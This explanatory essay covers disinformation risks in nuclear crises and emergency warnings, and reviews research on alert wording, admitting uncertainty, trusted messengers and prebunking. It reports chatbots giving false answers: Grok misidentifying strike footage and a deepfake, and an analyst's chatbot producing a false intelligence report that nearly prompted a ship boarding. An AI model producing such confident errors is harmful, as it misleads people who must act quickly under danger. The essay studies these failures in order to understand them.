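Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he could not be sure. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had seen nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

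It is uncertain how close the world came to war. Petrov's job was to report launches, not to order a retaliatory strike, and Russian officials have since said that Soviet rules required confirmation from several systems. But Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

Those fears matter because the same alarm means more to someone who already expects an attack. The rule is:

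*odds of an attack after an alarm = odds before it × (chance of an alarm if the attack is real ÷ chance of an alarm if it is not)*

Suppose a satellite warning system always detects a real attack and raises a false alarm on one shift in a thousand. An officer who puts the chance of an attack during the shift at 1 in 100,000 should raise that estimate to about 1% after an alarm. If a week of fabricated news has already raised the officer's starting estimate to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to about 50%, even though the satellite system works as before. If a radar that would miss only 1% of real attacks then detects nothing, the estimate falls back to about 1%. But this check takes time because ground radars cannot detect missiles until they rise above the horizon.

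### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. A worker at the state's emergency management agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The agency took 38 minutes to send a second alert saying the first was false.

The US military confirmed within minutes that nobody had launched a missile. The agency posted the news on Facebook and Twitter at about 8:20, but it had no message ready to cancel a phone alert, and staff lost time asking federal officials how to send one. A missile from North Korea would have landed after about 20 minutes, so for the last quarter of an hour, the lack of an explosion was stronger evidence of a false alarm than anything the state had sent to people's phones.

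Most residents searched for confirmation. Others drove to reach their families, and one widely shared video showed people lowering children into a storm drain. Searching and driving turned out to be sensible because the alert was false, but in a real attack they would have left many people outdoors, where flying glass and radioactive fallout do the most harm.

The public believed the alert, but the officers who would have advised the president did not. It might still have been dangerous if North Korean commanders had concluded that Americans were taking shelter because the United States was about to attack.

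### Lin's scenarios

In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin argues that AI could make mistakes like these more likely. He counts provocative posts and true but misleading information as part of the problem, along with falsehoods. In a passage Drollette quotes, Lin names four ways in which AI could raise the risk in nuclear command and control: it could spread disinformation further, give analysts more than they can handle, shorten the time for decisions, and play on weaknesses in how people think and how institutions work.

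AI-generated false leads can overload analysts and leave leaders less time to decide. A passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) describes a flood of plausible false leads, including fabricated eyewitness accounts and manipulated satellite data, that analysts must treat as possibly real. Unlike a desk checking rescue calls after a hurricane, analysts working within a missile's flight time cannot let the queue grow. They must either check each lead less carefully or use up minutes the leader needs for the decision.

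Lin's three scenarios are a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The third has a precedent in Able Archer, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It took place six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

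Lin also claims that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. This claim needs evidence more than any other part of the argument, and the scenarios can't provide it because they are hypothetical. It can be tested against some real cases from the past few years.

### The "dirty bomb" claims of October 2022

In October 2022, Russian forces were losing ground in southern Ukraine and preparing to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops across the Dnipro river. Russia's defence minister told several NATO counterparts by phone that Ukraine was planning to use a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. AFP's *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022) reports that a Russian general said the next day that two Ukrainian organisations had nearly finished building one.

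Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian nuclear policy scholar, argues that the claims came close to causing a war between NATO and Russia. In Drollette's summary of her essay, President Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, and to frighten Ukraine and its allies out of attacking the retreating troops. Other analysts at the time thought the claims might be only a distraction, according to AFP's *Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion* (2022).

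The campaign did not depend on synthetic media. The Slovenian government pointed out that one photograph Russia's foreign ministry published as evidence was years old and showed smoke detectors in Slovenia.

The United States, Britain and France rejected the story the same day the minister made his calls. A senior American military official said that the Pentagon monitored the matter "very closely on a daily basis", The Washington Times (2022) reports. International inspectors visited the sites at Ukraine's request and found no sign of a bomb programme.

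But the claim alarmed Western officials even though they knew it was false. Hennigan (2022) reported fears in Washington that it was a pretext for Russia to escalate, and Russia's defence ministry added to those fears by saying that its troops were preparing to operate amid radioactive contamination. A lie about nuclear weapons can raise tension because of what it suggests about the liar's plans, and better detection of fakes would not remove that danger.

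### Four days in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours between 7 and 10 May 2025, after India blamed Pakistan for a terrorist attack that had killed 26 civilians in April (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026, *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*). India's official policy is not to use nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan's allows early use against a conventional attack. Pakistani leaders' beliefs about how much damage India had done could therefore have affected whether the war turned nuclear.

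False reports began with the first strikes. According to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, Pakistani accounts posted fake videos of the damage early on 7 May, while Indian social media stayed quieter. An editor at BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, thought Indian officials had satisfied their audience by showing pictures of the strikes at press conferences. The relative quiet lasted only a day. Global Voices' *Guns gags and trolls* (2025) reports that on 8 May an Indian account called The Jaipur Dialogues urged people to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false".

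Much of the fabricated strike footage needed no AI. DW's *Fake news spreading after India strikes Pakistan* (2025) traced a video that supposedly showed missiles flying into Pakistan to earlier attacks on Israel. AI was more useful for faking statements by officials. In one deepfake, Pakistan's chief military spokesman admitted losing two fighter jets. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* reported that the clip appears to mix real footage of his news conference with fabricated material. BOOM found that Grok told a user who asked about the video that there was no evidence of AI.

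Grok also misidentified old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Nur Khan, an air base near Islamabad that India struck on 10 May, according to Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict*. Alt News' *Khartoum airport in Sudan viral as damage in Pakistan's Noor Khan airbase* identified the footage from the passenger planes on the tarmac, one with "Sudan" on its tail, and found that an Instagram user had posted it in March. Nur Khan is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, so anyone who believed that India had wrecked the base might have concluded that India was trying to disable those weapons. Stockwell cites the error as one that does nothing to reduce the risk of escalation, but there is no public evidence that a military officer relied on it.

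The most alarming fake, a recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, is also the hardest to confirm. Beaty and Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) both describe it, but neither names the commander, the account that posted it or a fact-checker who examined it. Modern Diplomacy adds that the fakes caused panic across the region, without saying who panicked or what they did. The recording may well have existed, but it is weak evidence that AI nearly caused a nuclear war.

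Another rumour claimed that India had hit Kirana Hills, a site in Pakistan that reportedly houses nuclear installations, and had caused a radiation leak. India's air force denied striking it. On 13 May, three days after the ceasefire, an X user posted a memo in which Pakistan's government appeared to confirm a leak in the north of the country shortly after midnight on 11 May. *'Confidential' Memo Does NOT Prove Radiation Leak In Northern Pakistan* (Malashenko, 2025) identified inconsistencies and spelling mistakes that pointed to forgery. According to Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake*, several verified accounts shared the memo, and the Indian website OpIndia published an article about the speculation.

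On 15 May, four days after the supposed leak, PTI's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) reported a statement from a spokesperson for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The spokesperson said that, based on the information available to the agency, there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan". The rumour could not have influenced the fighting, which had already ended. In a real leak, though, people nearby would have needed an answer within hours, as the late warnings at Chernobyl and Fukushima showed.

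### What reached decision-makers in South Asia

No public account shows that a fabricated item changed a military order in May 2025. The fakes did reach senior people in other ways. On 7 May Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told CNN that the evidence for shooting down Indian jets was all over social media. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by citing a British newspaper's front page that turned out to be a fake, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn found. Both were making public arguments, so these remarks don't show what information guided their private decisions. (India did lose aircraft, so Asif's claim was not baseless.)

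Fakes also took up official time. India's Press Information Bureau compiled a long list of false claims, including a rumour that cash machines would close for days. A reporter raised the radiation story at a US State Department briefing on 13 May, Hum News reports.

Ambiguous official signals may have mattered more. On 10 May, news reports said that Pakistan had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, and officials later denied it. *The Frightening Casualness of How India and Pakistan Talk about Nuclear Weapons*, in The Walrus, suggests that this may have been a deliberate signal. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood writes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that, without dialogue, the two countries often raise fears of nuclear war through rhetoric instead of formal alerts. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell a fake alert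 from a deliberate signal.

The Stimson Center, an American think tank, concluded in *Four Days in May* (2025) that, weeks later, unprecedented misinformation and disinformation still obscured what had happened. That makes it harder to tell whether any reports influenced either government, and if so which ones.

### Whether leaders are insulated from fakes

Sceptics reply that nuclear decisions do not depend on social media. Governments have satellites, radars, intercepted communications and direct lines to one another. The Hawaii alert and the dirty bomb claims support this view, because in both cases officials quickly established the facts from their own sources. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that leaders do not want to hand launch decisions to a machine, and quotes a study that concluded AI is unlikely to have a "material impact on nuclear command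 and control".

But fakes have reached leaders without AI. In November 2008, during the attacks on Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister got through to Pakistan's president and threatened war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. In 2016 Asif, then also defence minister, responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Cloned voices would make a call like the one in 2008 easier to fake.

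False information can also affect a crisis through public pressure. Even a leader with excellent intelligence may find it hard to show restraint if voters wrongly believe that the enemy has destroyed a city or is about to surrender. A former Indian director general of military operations told BASIC, a British organisation that works on nuclear risks, that only about 30% of a war takes place on the battlefield and the rest is "optics". This is plausible, but it is one officer's impression, and India and Pakistan agreed to stop fighting while nationalist falsehoods were still spreading.

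Governments also use open-source intelligence, meaning analysis of public material such as commercial satellite images. During the 2026 Iran war, people posted fabricated satellite images and set up accounts posing as open-source investigators, according to the Taipei Times (2026). An invisible watermark from Google's AI tools helped expose one of the images. A national intelligence agency can check a suspicious picture against images from its own satellites, but journalists, smaller countries and the public usually cannot.

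The best evidence that AI can mislead a military from the inside comes from the same war. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

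Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and cancelled the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The account depends on four anonymous sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. "Almost started a war" is one person's judgement, and China might have answered a boarding with a protest instead. Even so, the case weakens the argument that classified channels protect leaders from AI errors, because the mistake came from an American analyst's own tool rather than a fake planted by an adversary. Schuler also reports that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

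It also shows how hesitation can help. The ship would still have been at sea an hour later, so there was almost no harm in taking time to check. An analyst using the same chatbot to interpret a missile warning would have had far less time to find the error.

### Hotlines, sensors and confirmation rules

Most existing safeguards predate AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. It carried text instead of voice, which reduced mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. India and Pakistan have a line between their directors of military operations, and a call on this line on 10 May 2025 arranged the ceasefire.

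A hotline helps only if governments use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. Sood considers the failure to use established channels during crises a serious weakness that leaves India and Pakistan dependent on outsiders to find a way out. Officials can also lie over direct lines, as Russia's defence minister did when he made the dirty bomb claims in direct calls.

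Notification agreements commit countries to tell each other about events that might look like an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce ballistic missile launches in advance, and India and Pakistan made a similar agreement about tests in 2005. In 2007, India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of any accident involving nuclear weapons that could spread radiation. Such an agreement would let a government answer a rumour like the one about Kirana Hills within hours, if the other side trusted the answer. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) lists such confidence-building measures among the mechanisms that have helped end earlier crises between the two countries.

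Independent sensors protect against technical errors. If satellites and radars each raised one ten-minute false alarm a year, from unrelated causes, the alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. This protection disappears if both sensor systems feed the same faulty software, or if one AI system summarises both for the commander.

Rules requiring confirmation make people wait for that second source. The dispute is over how long a country can safely wait, which depends on whether its weapons would survive a first strike. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls this encouraging but warns that AI elsewhere in the system could give leaders false confidence in their information. In the case of the Chinese ship, people made every decision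 and still nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake. A stronger rule would require an analyst to trace any AI-generated finding to its original source before a report could prompt military action.

Newer proposals are meant to make communication between leaders harder to fake or cut off. CATALINK, an idea developed by the Institute for Security and Technology in California, would give the leaders of nuclear-armed states devices for exchanging short, encrypted messages without relying on the internet. Such authentication would have stopped the caller in 2008, but it would not guarantee that a message was true. Governments would also have to install the system and practise using it before a crisis. Modern Diplomacy's article proposes that India and Pakistan use their existing lines to report suspected deepfakes and check them together. Each government would have to admit which fakes worried it,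 which could be awkward if its own supporters had made them.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The main disagreement is whether AI-made or AI-distorted information changes what nuclear decision-makers do. Governments already hold much of the evidence. After a crisis, an inquiry with access to classified records could list every false report that reached a leader's briefing, when it arrived, whether AI played a part, how long analysts took to reject it, and whether it changed an alert level or an order. India and Pakistan are unlikely to open such records soon, but each could do the work privately and publish the totals. The Pentagon could start by comparing error rates in intelligence reports written with and without AI, because one averted boarding does not show whether the chatbot made mistakes more often than analysts working alone.

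Experiments could separate Lin's four channels. A company tested deepfakes in simulated operations and says they misled even experienced war planners, according to GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. The company is describing its own work, so independent researchers should repeat the test with serving or retired officers. Every team would receive the same sensor data about a possible attack, but only some would also see old footage or AI fakes, as in the proposed evacuation drills. Researchers would record how likely each team thought it was that the attack was real, how long the team spent checking, and whether it recommended raising the alert.

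Sceptics would be right about nuclear command if all the teams reached similar estimates and decisions. If the teams that saw AI fakes were quicker to recommend an alert than those that saw old footage, the fakes would be adding false urgency. If they only took longer to reach the same decision, the fakes would do harm mainly after a missile warning, when a five-minute delay could use up most of the time available.

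## Official warnings and trusted messengers

Many measures might protect crisis-time epistemic capacity, a society's ability to learn the facts and agree in time to act. Three questions help to judge each one. Does it take effect within the decision window, the time between the first sign of danger and the last moment when acting still helps? Does it work for people who distrust the government? What happens if the authority using it is wrong?

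A government can publish a web page about rumours within minutes, but the page helps only people who are willing to believe the government. A power to delete false posts would protect even people who distrust officials, but an official who mistook a true report of a radiation leak for a rumour could delete the only warning people had.

### How alerts reach phones

Many countries send emergency alerts by cell broadcast, in which each mobile mast transmits one message on a channel that every phone in range monitors. The network sends text messages separately to each number, so they queue when many people are using their phones at once. A broadcast takes no longer to reach ten thousand phones than ten, needs no list of numbers and reaches visitors as well as residents. Communication Currents, a magazine about communication research, reports that American phones receive alerts about imminent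 threats unless their owners turn the alerts off.

An American phone alert starts with an authorised official, such as a county emergency manager. A gateway run by FEMA then approves it, formats it and passes it to the phone companies, according to the National Academies. No social media company or chatbot handles the alert, so a platform cannot bury it under fakes. A survey by the research organisation RAND found that 91% of Americans received the national test alert, according to The Alerting Authority's podcast *Do Alerts Really Work?*. The system still needs working phone masts, and after Hurricane Helene, fallen masts and power cuts stopped people in Rutherford County from reaching anyone, as Long describes.

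Phones display an emergency alert without checking that the sender is genuine, because the designers wanted every phone to show it, even one without a valid subscription. *This is Your President Speaking* (2019) demonstrated the first practical forgery of a Presidential Alert, a type that Americans cannot switch off, using radio equipment that anyone can buy. It calculated that four small transmitters could reach most of a 50,000-seat stadium. A forger has to be near the victims, so fooling a whole country would take an enormous number of transmitters, but a single false alert in a stadium could start a deadly crush.

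Text messages are easier to forge than cell broadcasts, because a sender can fake the name on a text from anywhere. Britain's trials in 2013 and 2014 nevertheless favoured text messages, and *Testing the public’s response to receiving severe flood warnings* argues that the trials underestimated the danger of forgery. Britain later chose cell broadcast.

Authorised senders can also misuse the system. The sociologist Jeannette Sutton of the University at Albany told Congress that the American system does not restrict what kinds of message an organisation can send. Sutton (2025), in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, counts more than 40 types of alert that states have created for missing people, such as the Purple Alert and the Gold Alert, and few people know what the names mean. Someone who switches alerts off after a statewide message at 3 a.m. will also miss an evacuation alert while travelling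 in another state. Texas sends the most alerts about abducted children and has the highest share of people who have switched alerts off, though this does not prove that one caused the other.

### What a warning should contain

Sutton testified that every warning needs five things: the source, the hazard and its effects, the location, the time, and guidance on what to do. In the town with the tsunami, a complete alert might read: "Harbour County sheriff: A tsunami will reach the coast at 3:45 pm. It can sweep away cars and houses. If you are below Highway 1, go uphill to the high school now." That takes about 160 characters. American alerts could have only 90 until phone companies raised the limit to 360.

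In *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of leaving out one of the five. Participants read a 90-character alert and answered questions about how well they understood it and whether they would look for more information before acting. The table gives the share of each group that scored above the median for all participants.

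| Version of the alert | Understood what to do | Inclined to search first |
|---|---|---|
| All five contents | 52% | 46% |
| No source | 64% | 40% |
| No hazard | 47% | 50% |
| No location | 59% | 50% |
| No time | 58% | 40% |
| No guidance | 17% | 66% |

Leaving out the guidance had by far the worst effect, reducing understanding and increasing milling, the search for more information before acting. Leaving out the hazard made people less likely to grasp the risk or feel that it applied to them. Removing the source or the time seemed to help slightly, but those differences were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports including clear guidance more strongly than it supports requiring all five elements in every alert.

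Longer messages helped most with unfamiliar hazards. For a radiological emergency, 28% of participants who saw a 90-character alert scored above the median for understanding, compared with 62% of those who saw a 1,380-character alert. The share inclined to look for more information before acting was 67% with the short alert and 51% with the long one. Even emergency managers in the focus groups said a short alert would make them look for more information before taking shelter. Other focus groups found 1,380 characters too long. In follow-up experiments, 280-character alerts did better than 90- or 140-character alerts on understanding, belief and intention to comply, according to START's *Study shows longer emergency text alerts improve safety*.

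*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) tested alerts about five hazards, including an infectious disease and a chemical release. People who read a complete alert with standard wording understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to act on it than people who read the kinds of alert agencies send now. *Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of removing one piece of content at a time, using alerts about a wildfire and a chemical release, and found that the effect of an omission depended on the hazard. Officials who are short of space therefore cannot rely on a single ranking of what to cut for every hazard.

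All these experiments asked people who were in no danger what they would do. Bean and colleagues also surveyed residents of Boulder, Colorado, after a severe flood. Those who had received more information about when the flood would arrive said they started avoiding flood areas sooner. People's fear was unrelated to how long they delayed, which counts against writing alerts to scare people. More than a quarter of recipients thought the alert was not for them, perhaps because it used the phrase "in this area". Sutton (2025), in *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*, advises naming familiar landmarks instead. The survey relied on memory, and attentive people may both collect more information and act sooner.

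Most agencies do not follow the research. Olson's *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* analysed 6,080 American alerts sent between 2012 and April 2022, excluding those from the National Weather Service and those about missing people. Only 2.9% of the 90-character alerts included all five recommended pieces of information, compared with 21.1% of the 360-character ones. Overall, 8.5% did. The longer alerts had room for all five, but most still left something out.

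Officials get little training in writing alerts. Before an agency can send them, one employee has to take a two-hour online course and one has to send a test message. The monthly test checks the software, so a message reading "Test, Test, Test" is enough to pass. Sutton's team trained more than 500 emergency managers, but its federal contract ended in May 2025. She now sells such training privately, which gives her a financial interest in her call for national training standards, although the analysis of past alerts supports it.

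Writing a better alert takes time that residents could have used to leave. In the earlier evacuation example, residents have 30 minutes to spare and take 20 on average to set out. If residents have *s* minutes to spare and officials spend *w* extra minutes on the wording, the better alert saves people only if it cuts the average time to leave from *m* to less than

*m* × (1 − *w*/*s*).

Three extra minutes of writing are worthwhile here only if the average falls below 18 minutes. Officials can avoid this trade-off by preparing the wording in advance. *The Warning Lexicon* supplies ready-made statements about each hazard and the matching protective action, so someone under pressure only has to add the place and time.

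Vague wording also encourages rumours. In *Lessons on rumoring, style, and consistency from a haz-mat message*, Sutton describes a wildfire alert, near a marijuana farm, that mentioned "hazardous materials" without naming them. She jokes that residents might guess that the danger was getting high from the smoke. A chatbot asked about the alert would have had no better information than the residents did.

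### Admitting uncertainty and cancelling alerts

Officials often have to speak before they know much. Guides to crisis communication usually recommend that they say what they know, what they do not know, and when they will give the next update. The time of the next update may matter most during an evacuation, because it gives people a reason to stop checking their phones. *A system under strain* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, argues that small delays in clarification can have disproportionate consequences in a crisis. The charity is judging from its fact-checking experience and did not measure the effects of delay. It also proposes a national plan for information emergencies, with thresholds and procedures agreed beforehand.

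Officials may worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure lowered trust only slightly, while saying vaguely that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. An official is therefore better off saying "between 10 and 40 people" than "the number is unclear".

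Candour can still make people less willing to act. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen and colleagues, 2021) tested different descriptions of a vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered trust. In a long epidemic, the trust may matter more than the lost vaccinations, because officials will need it again. Before a tsunami, there is no time to benefit from the added trust, so officials should be open about the hazard and firm about the action: "We do not yet know how high the wave will be. Leave now."

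Overconfidence is especially harmful when officials turn out to be wrong. In March 2020, WHO posted as a "fact" that Covid-19 was not airborne, but it later acknowledged that the virus does spread through the air. If WHO had written that it had not yet found evidence of airborne spread and was still looking, it could have changed its advice without contradicting itself, and people might have opened their windows in the meantime.

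Waiting for certainty is not a solution either. *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan* describes a workshop at which a participant recalled Japanese colleagues arguing for sending alerts even if some prove to be a "swing and miss". The research on tornado warnings suggests that the public would forgive occasional false alarms. It would be less likely to forgive an authority that left one uncorrected.

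On 12 January 2020, a worker in Ontario mistakenly sent an alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear plant, near Toronto. The province took 108 minutes to send a second alert saying there was no emergency, nearly three times as long as Hawaii had taken to correct its false missile alert in 2018. Over two days, people placed more than 32,000 orders for potassium iodide, a tablet that protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, although the first alert had said that nobody needed to do anything.

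A cancellation should use the same channel and sender as the warning. French authorities practise this. *A new dataset on milling time and public perception* (Douvinet, Atmani and colleagues, 2024) describes a tsunami test in January 2024 along the Mediterranean coast, in which phones received a warning and, about an hour later, a message ending the test. The warning linked to a questionnaire that asked how long people would take to evacuate, which 9,446 people completed. The respondents were not typical, since they had to trust an unfamiliar link, but other governments could use their own tests to collect such data.

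Officials could also use the first alert to guard against false cancellations. If it said the all-clear would arrive only as another phone alert, residents could ignore a chatbot's claim that the warning was over. This would work even for people who distrusted officials, since they would only need to know which channel to watch. The safeguard would fail if phone masts went down before the all-clear, so the alert should name a radio station as a second source.

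### Messengers people already know

People who distrust the government may still believe a nurse, a priest or a neighbour. The strongest evidence for this comes from a trial in Sierra Leone that began two years before Ebola arrived. Christensen, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Building Resilient Health Systems*, randomly chose some government clinics to hold meetings where patients and staff agreed on improvements, and others to give awards to good staff. During the epidemic, areas with either scheme reported about 60% more Ebola cases than areas with neither, and fewer patients died. The researchers attribute the higher count to more patients coming forward, not to more infection.

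People in the trial went to the clinics because they had learned that staff would treat them decently, without anyone in the trial correcting a rumour about Ebola. This supports Shamasunder's argument about eastern Congo, where many people had bad experiences of the health system long before the 2026 outbreak. Because this trust comes from experience, a government cannot create it in the week an outbreak begins.

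Outreach can work somewhat faster if the messengers already live in the community. In 2014, Liberia's government sent volunteers door to door in their own neighbourhoods in the capital, Monrovia. Tsai, Morse and Blair (2020), in *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings*, found that residents the volunteers reached were more willing to follow Ebola rules and trusted the government more. They argue that people believed the volunteers because neighbours could hold them to account. They relied on surveys instead of a random trial, so the volunteers may have reached people who were already more cooperative.

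In a Covid-19 trial in May 2020, Banerjee, Alsan and colleagues sent 25 million people in West Bengal, India, text messages linking to a video by Abhijit Banerjee, a Nobel prize-winning economist who grew up in the state. People in other areas received a link to government information. *Messages on COVID-19 Prevention in India* (2020) reports that the video doubled the rate at which people reported symptoms to community health workers and cut travel outside the village by about a fifth. The video differed from the government information in its message as well as its messenger, so the trial cannot show how much of the effect came from Banerjee's reputation.

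In the United States, Breza and colleagues (2021) paid for Facebook advertisements in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home over Thanksgiving and Christmas. People in counties that received more of the advertisements travelled about one percentage point less before the holidays, and postcode areas that received more had 3.5% fewer infections afterwards. The effects were small, but the researchers measured them during a real epidemic, using phone locations and case counts rather than self-reports.

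A respected messenger doesn't always help. In a trial of Facebook messages about wildfire smoke, Aminpour Mohammadabadi, Helgeson and Ferraro found that adding an academic messenger to a story-based message changed its effect by 3.9%, with a likely range from −1.1% to 9.1%, so the messenger may have made no difference. Local officials aren't always more credible either. On a six-point scale, Boulder residents rated the believability of messages from local officials at 5.61, from national bodies at 5.53, and from friends, family and colleagues at 5.38. Some people in Denver doubted a radiological alert from the city's police, and one asked, "What in the world do they know about radiological warnings that I don't?" START found national agencies such as the National Weather Service the most credible. People may be judging whether the sender knows about the particular danger.

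Radio Télévision Mont Bleu, a station in Bunia, combines a local messenger with expert advice. ABC News' *As Ebola spreads in Congo* (2026) describes a 45-minute programme that the station began broadcasting at 10 a.m. each day after the outbreak started. Health specialists give updates and answer callers' questions, and jingles about the virus play between programmes. The programme can answer a new rumour the next morning, and it reaches people without smartphones. But no one has yet measured whether listeners seek care sooner. Clinics usually record when each patient fell ill and when they arrived, so health officials could compare the delay in villages within the station's range with the delay in similar villages beyond it.

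Local news may be most useful straight after a phone alert. In Boulder, about a third of people were checking local media before the first alert, and almost half were doing so within 15 minutes of it. A station that has the evacuation map ready can shorten people's search for information after an alert. After Hurricane Helene, Blue Ridge Public Radio carried official briefings for listeners who had battery or car radios but no phone signal. This plausibly helped a great deal, though nobody compared towns that could hear the station with towns that could not.

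FEMA has published pages answering rumours in several disasters, starting with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. After Hurricane Helene, for example, it explained that a $750 emergency payment was neither a loan nor the most a family could receive. Such pages give reporters and local officials something to quote. But survivors need an internet connection and have to think of looking, and those who believe that FEMA is seizing houses have little reason to believe its denial. A church that read the same answers aloud might reach and persuade more of them. No trial has shown that the pages led people to apply for aid sooner.

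Familiar messengers can also spread errors. After Katrina, the mayor of New Orleans repeated false stories of murder, and people believed him partly because he was mayor. It is unclear how well familiar messengers help against synthetic media. *Combating AI-generated misinformation in public communication after large-scale crises* (Zhuang and Ma, 2025) set out to compare how well official agencies, news organisations and social media users help people recognise AI-made falsehoods after natural disasters.

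### Warning before a falsehood or correcting it after

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or deceptive technique before they meet it. It seems suited to fast crises because officials can do it months ahead, whereas they can correct a falsehood only once it is already spreading. Many false claims recur. Before every hurricane season, for example, a county could deny the recurring claim that officials will check immigration status at shelters.

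Trials have produced conflicting results on whether it works better to warn people before they see false claims or correct the claims afterwards. Jolley and Douglas (2017), in *Prevention is better than cure*, gave participants conspiracy theories about vaccines and arguments against them. The arguments raised people's intention to vaccinate a fictional child only if they came before the conspiracy theories. Brashier and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people true and false headlines and labelled each one true or false before, during or after reading. A week later, labels shown after reading had reduced mistakes about the headlines by 25%, compared with 9% for labels shown during reading and 6% for labels shown before. Both results may be right, because the first trial measured intentions and used detailed arguments, while the second measured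 memory and used one-word labels.

Bruns and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison of prebunking and correction, testing them on 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland with misinformation about climate change or Covid-19. Both made people less vulnerable to the misinformation, and corrections did slightly better. Some participants learned that the message came from the European Commission. This made no difference overall, but corrections attributed to the Commission did less to discredit the misinformation among people who distrusted the European Union.

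Prebunking can also teach people to recognise a manipulation technique, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options, instead of answering a particular claim. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about these techniques as YouTube advertisements. Among 22,632 users who answered a question within a day, those who had seen a video identified the technique about 5% more often. The study tested recognition on a real platform, but not whether anyone stopped believing or sharing false posts.

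The benefits of prebunking fade with time. In five experiments with more than 11,000 people, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the benefits could last about a month after a text or video but faded sooner after an online game, and that reminders made them last longer. The effects of fact-checks also vary in how long they last. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) found that fact-checks lowered false beliefs by 0.59 points on a five-point scale in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and that most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Carey and colleagues (2022) tested fact-checks about Covid-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada and found that the gains disappeared over time, even when people saw several. A warning about fake tsunami videos would therefore need repeating about once a month, which few coastal counties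 would manage.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* recommends both methods, as well as using trusted sources. Its writers include Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, who did much of the research on prebunking.

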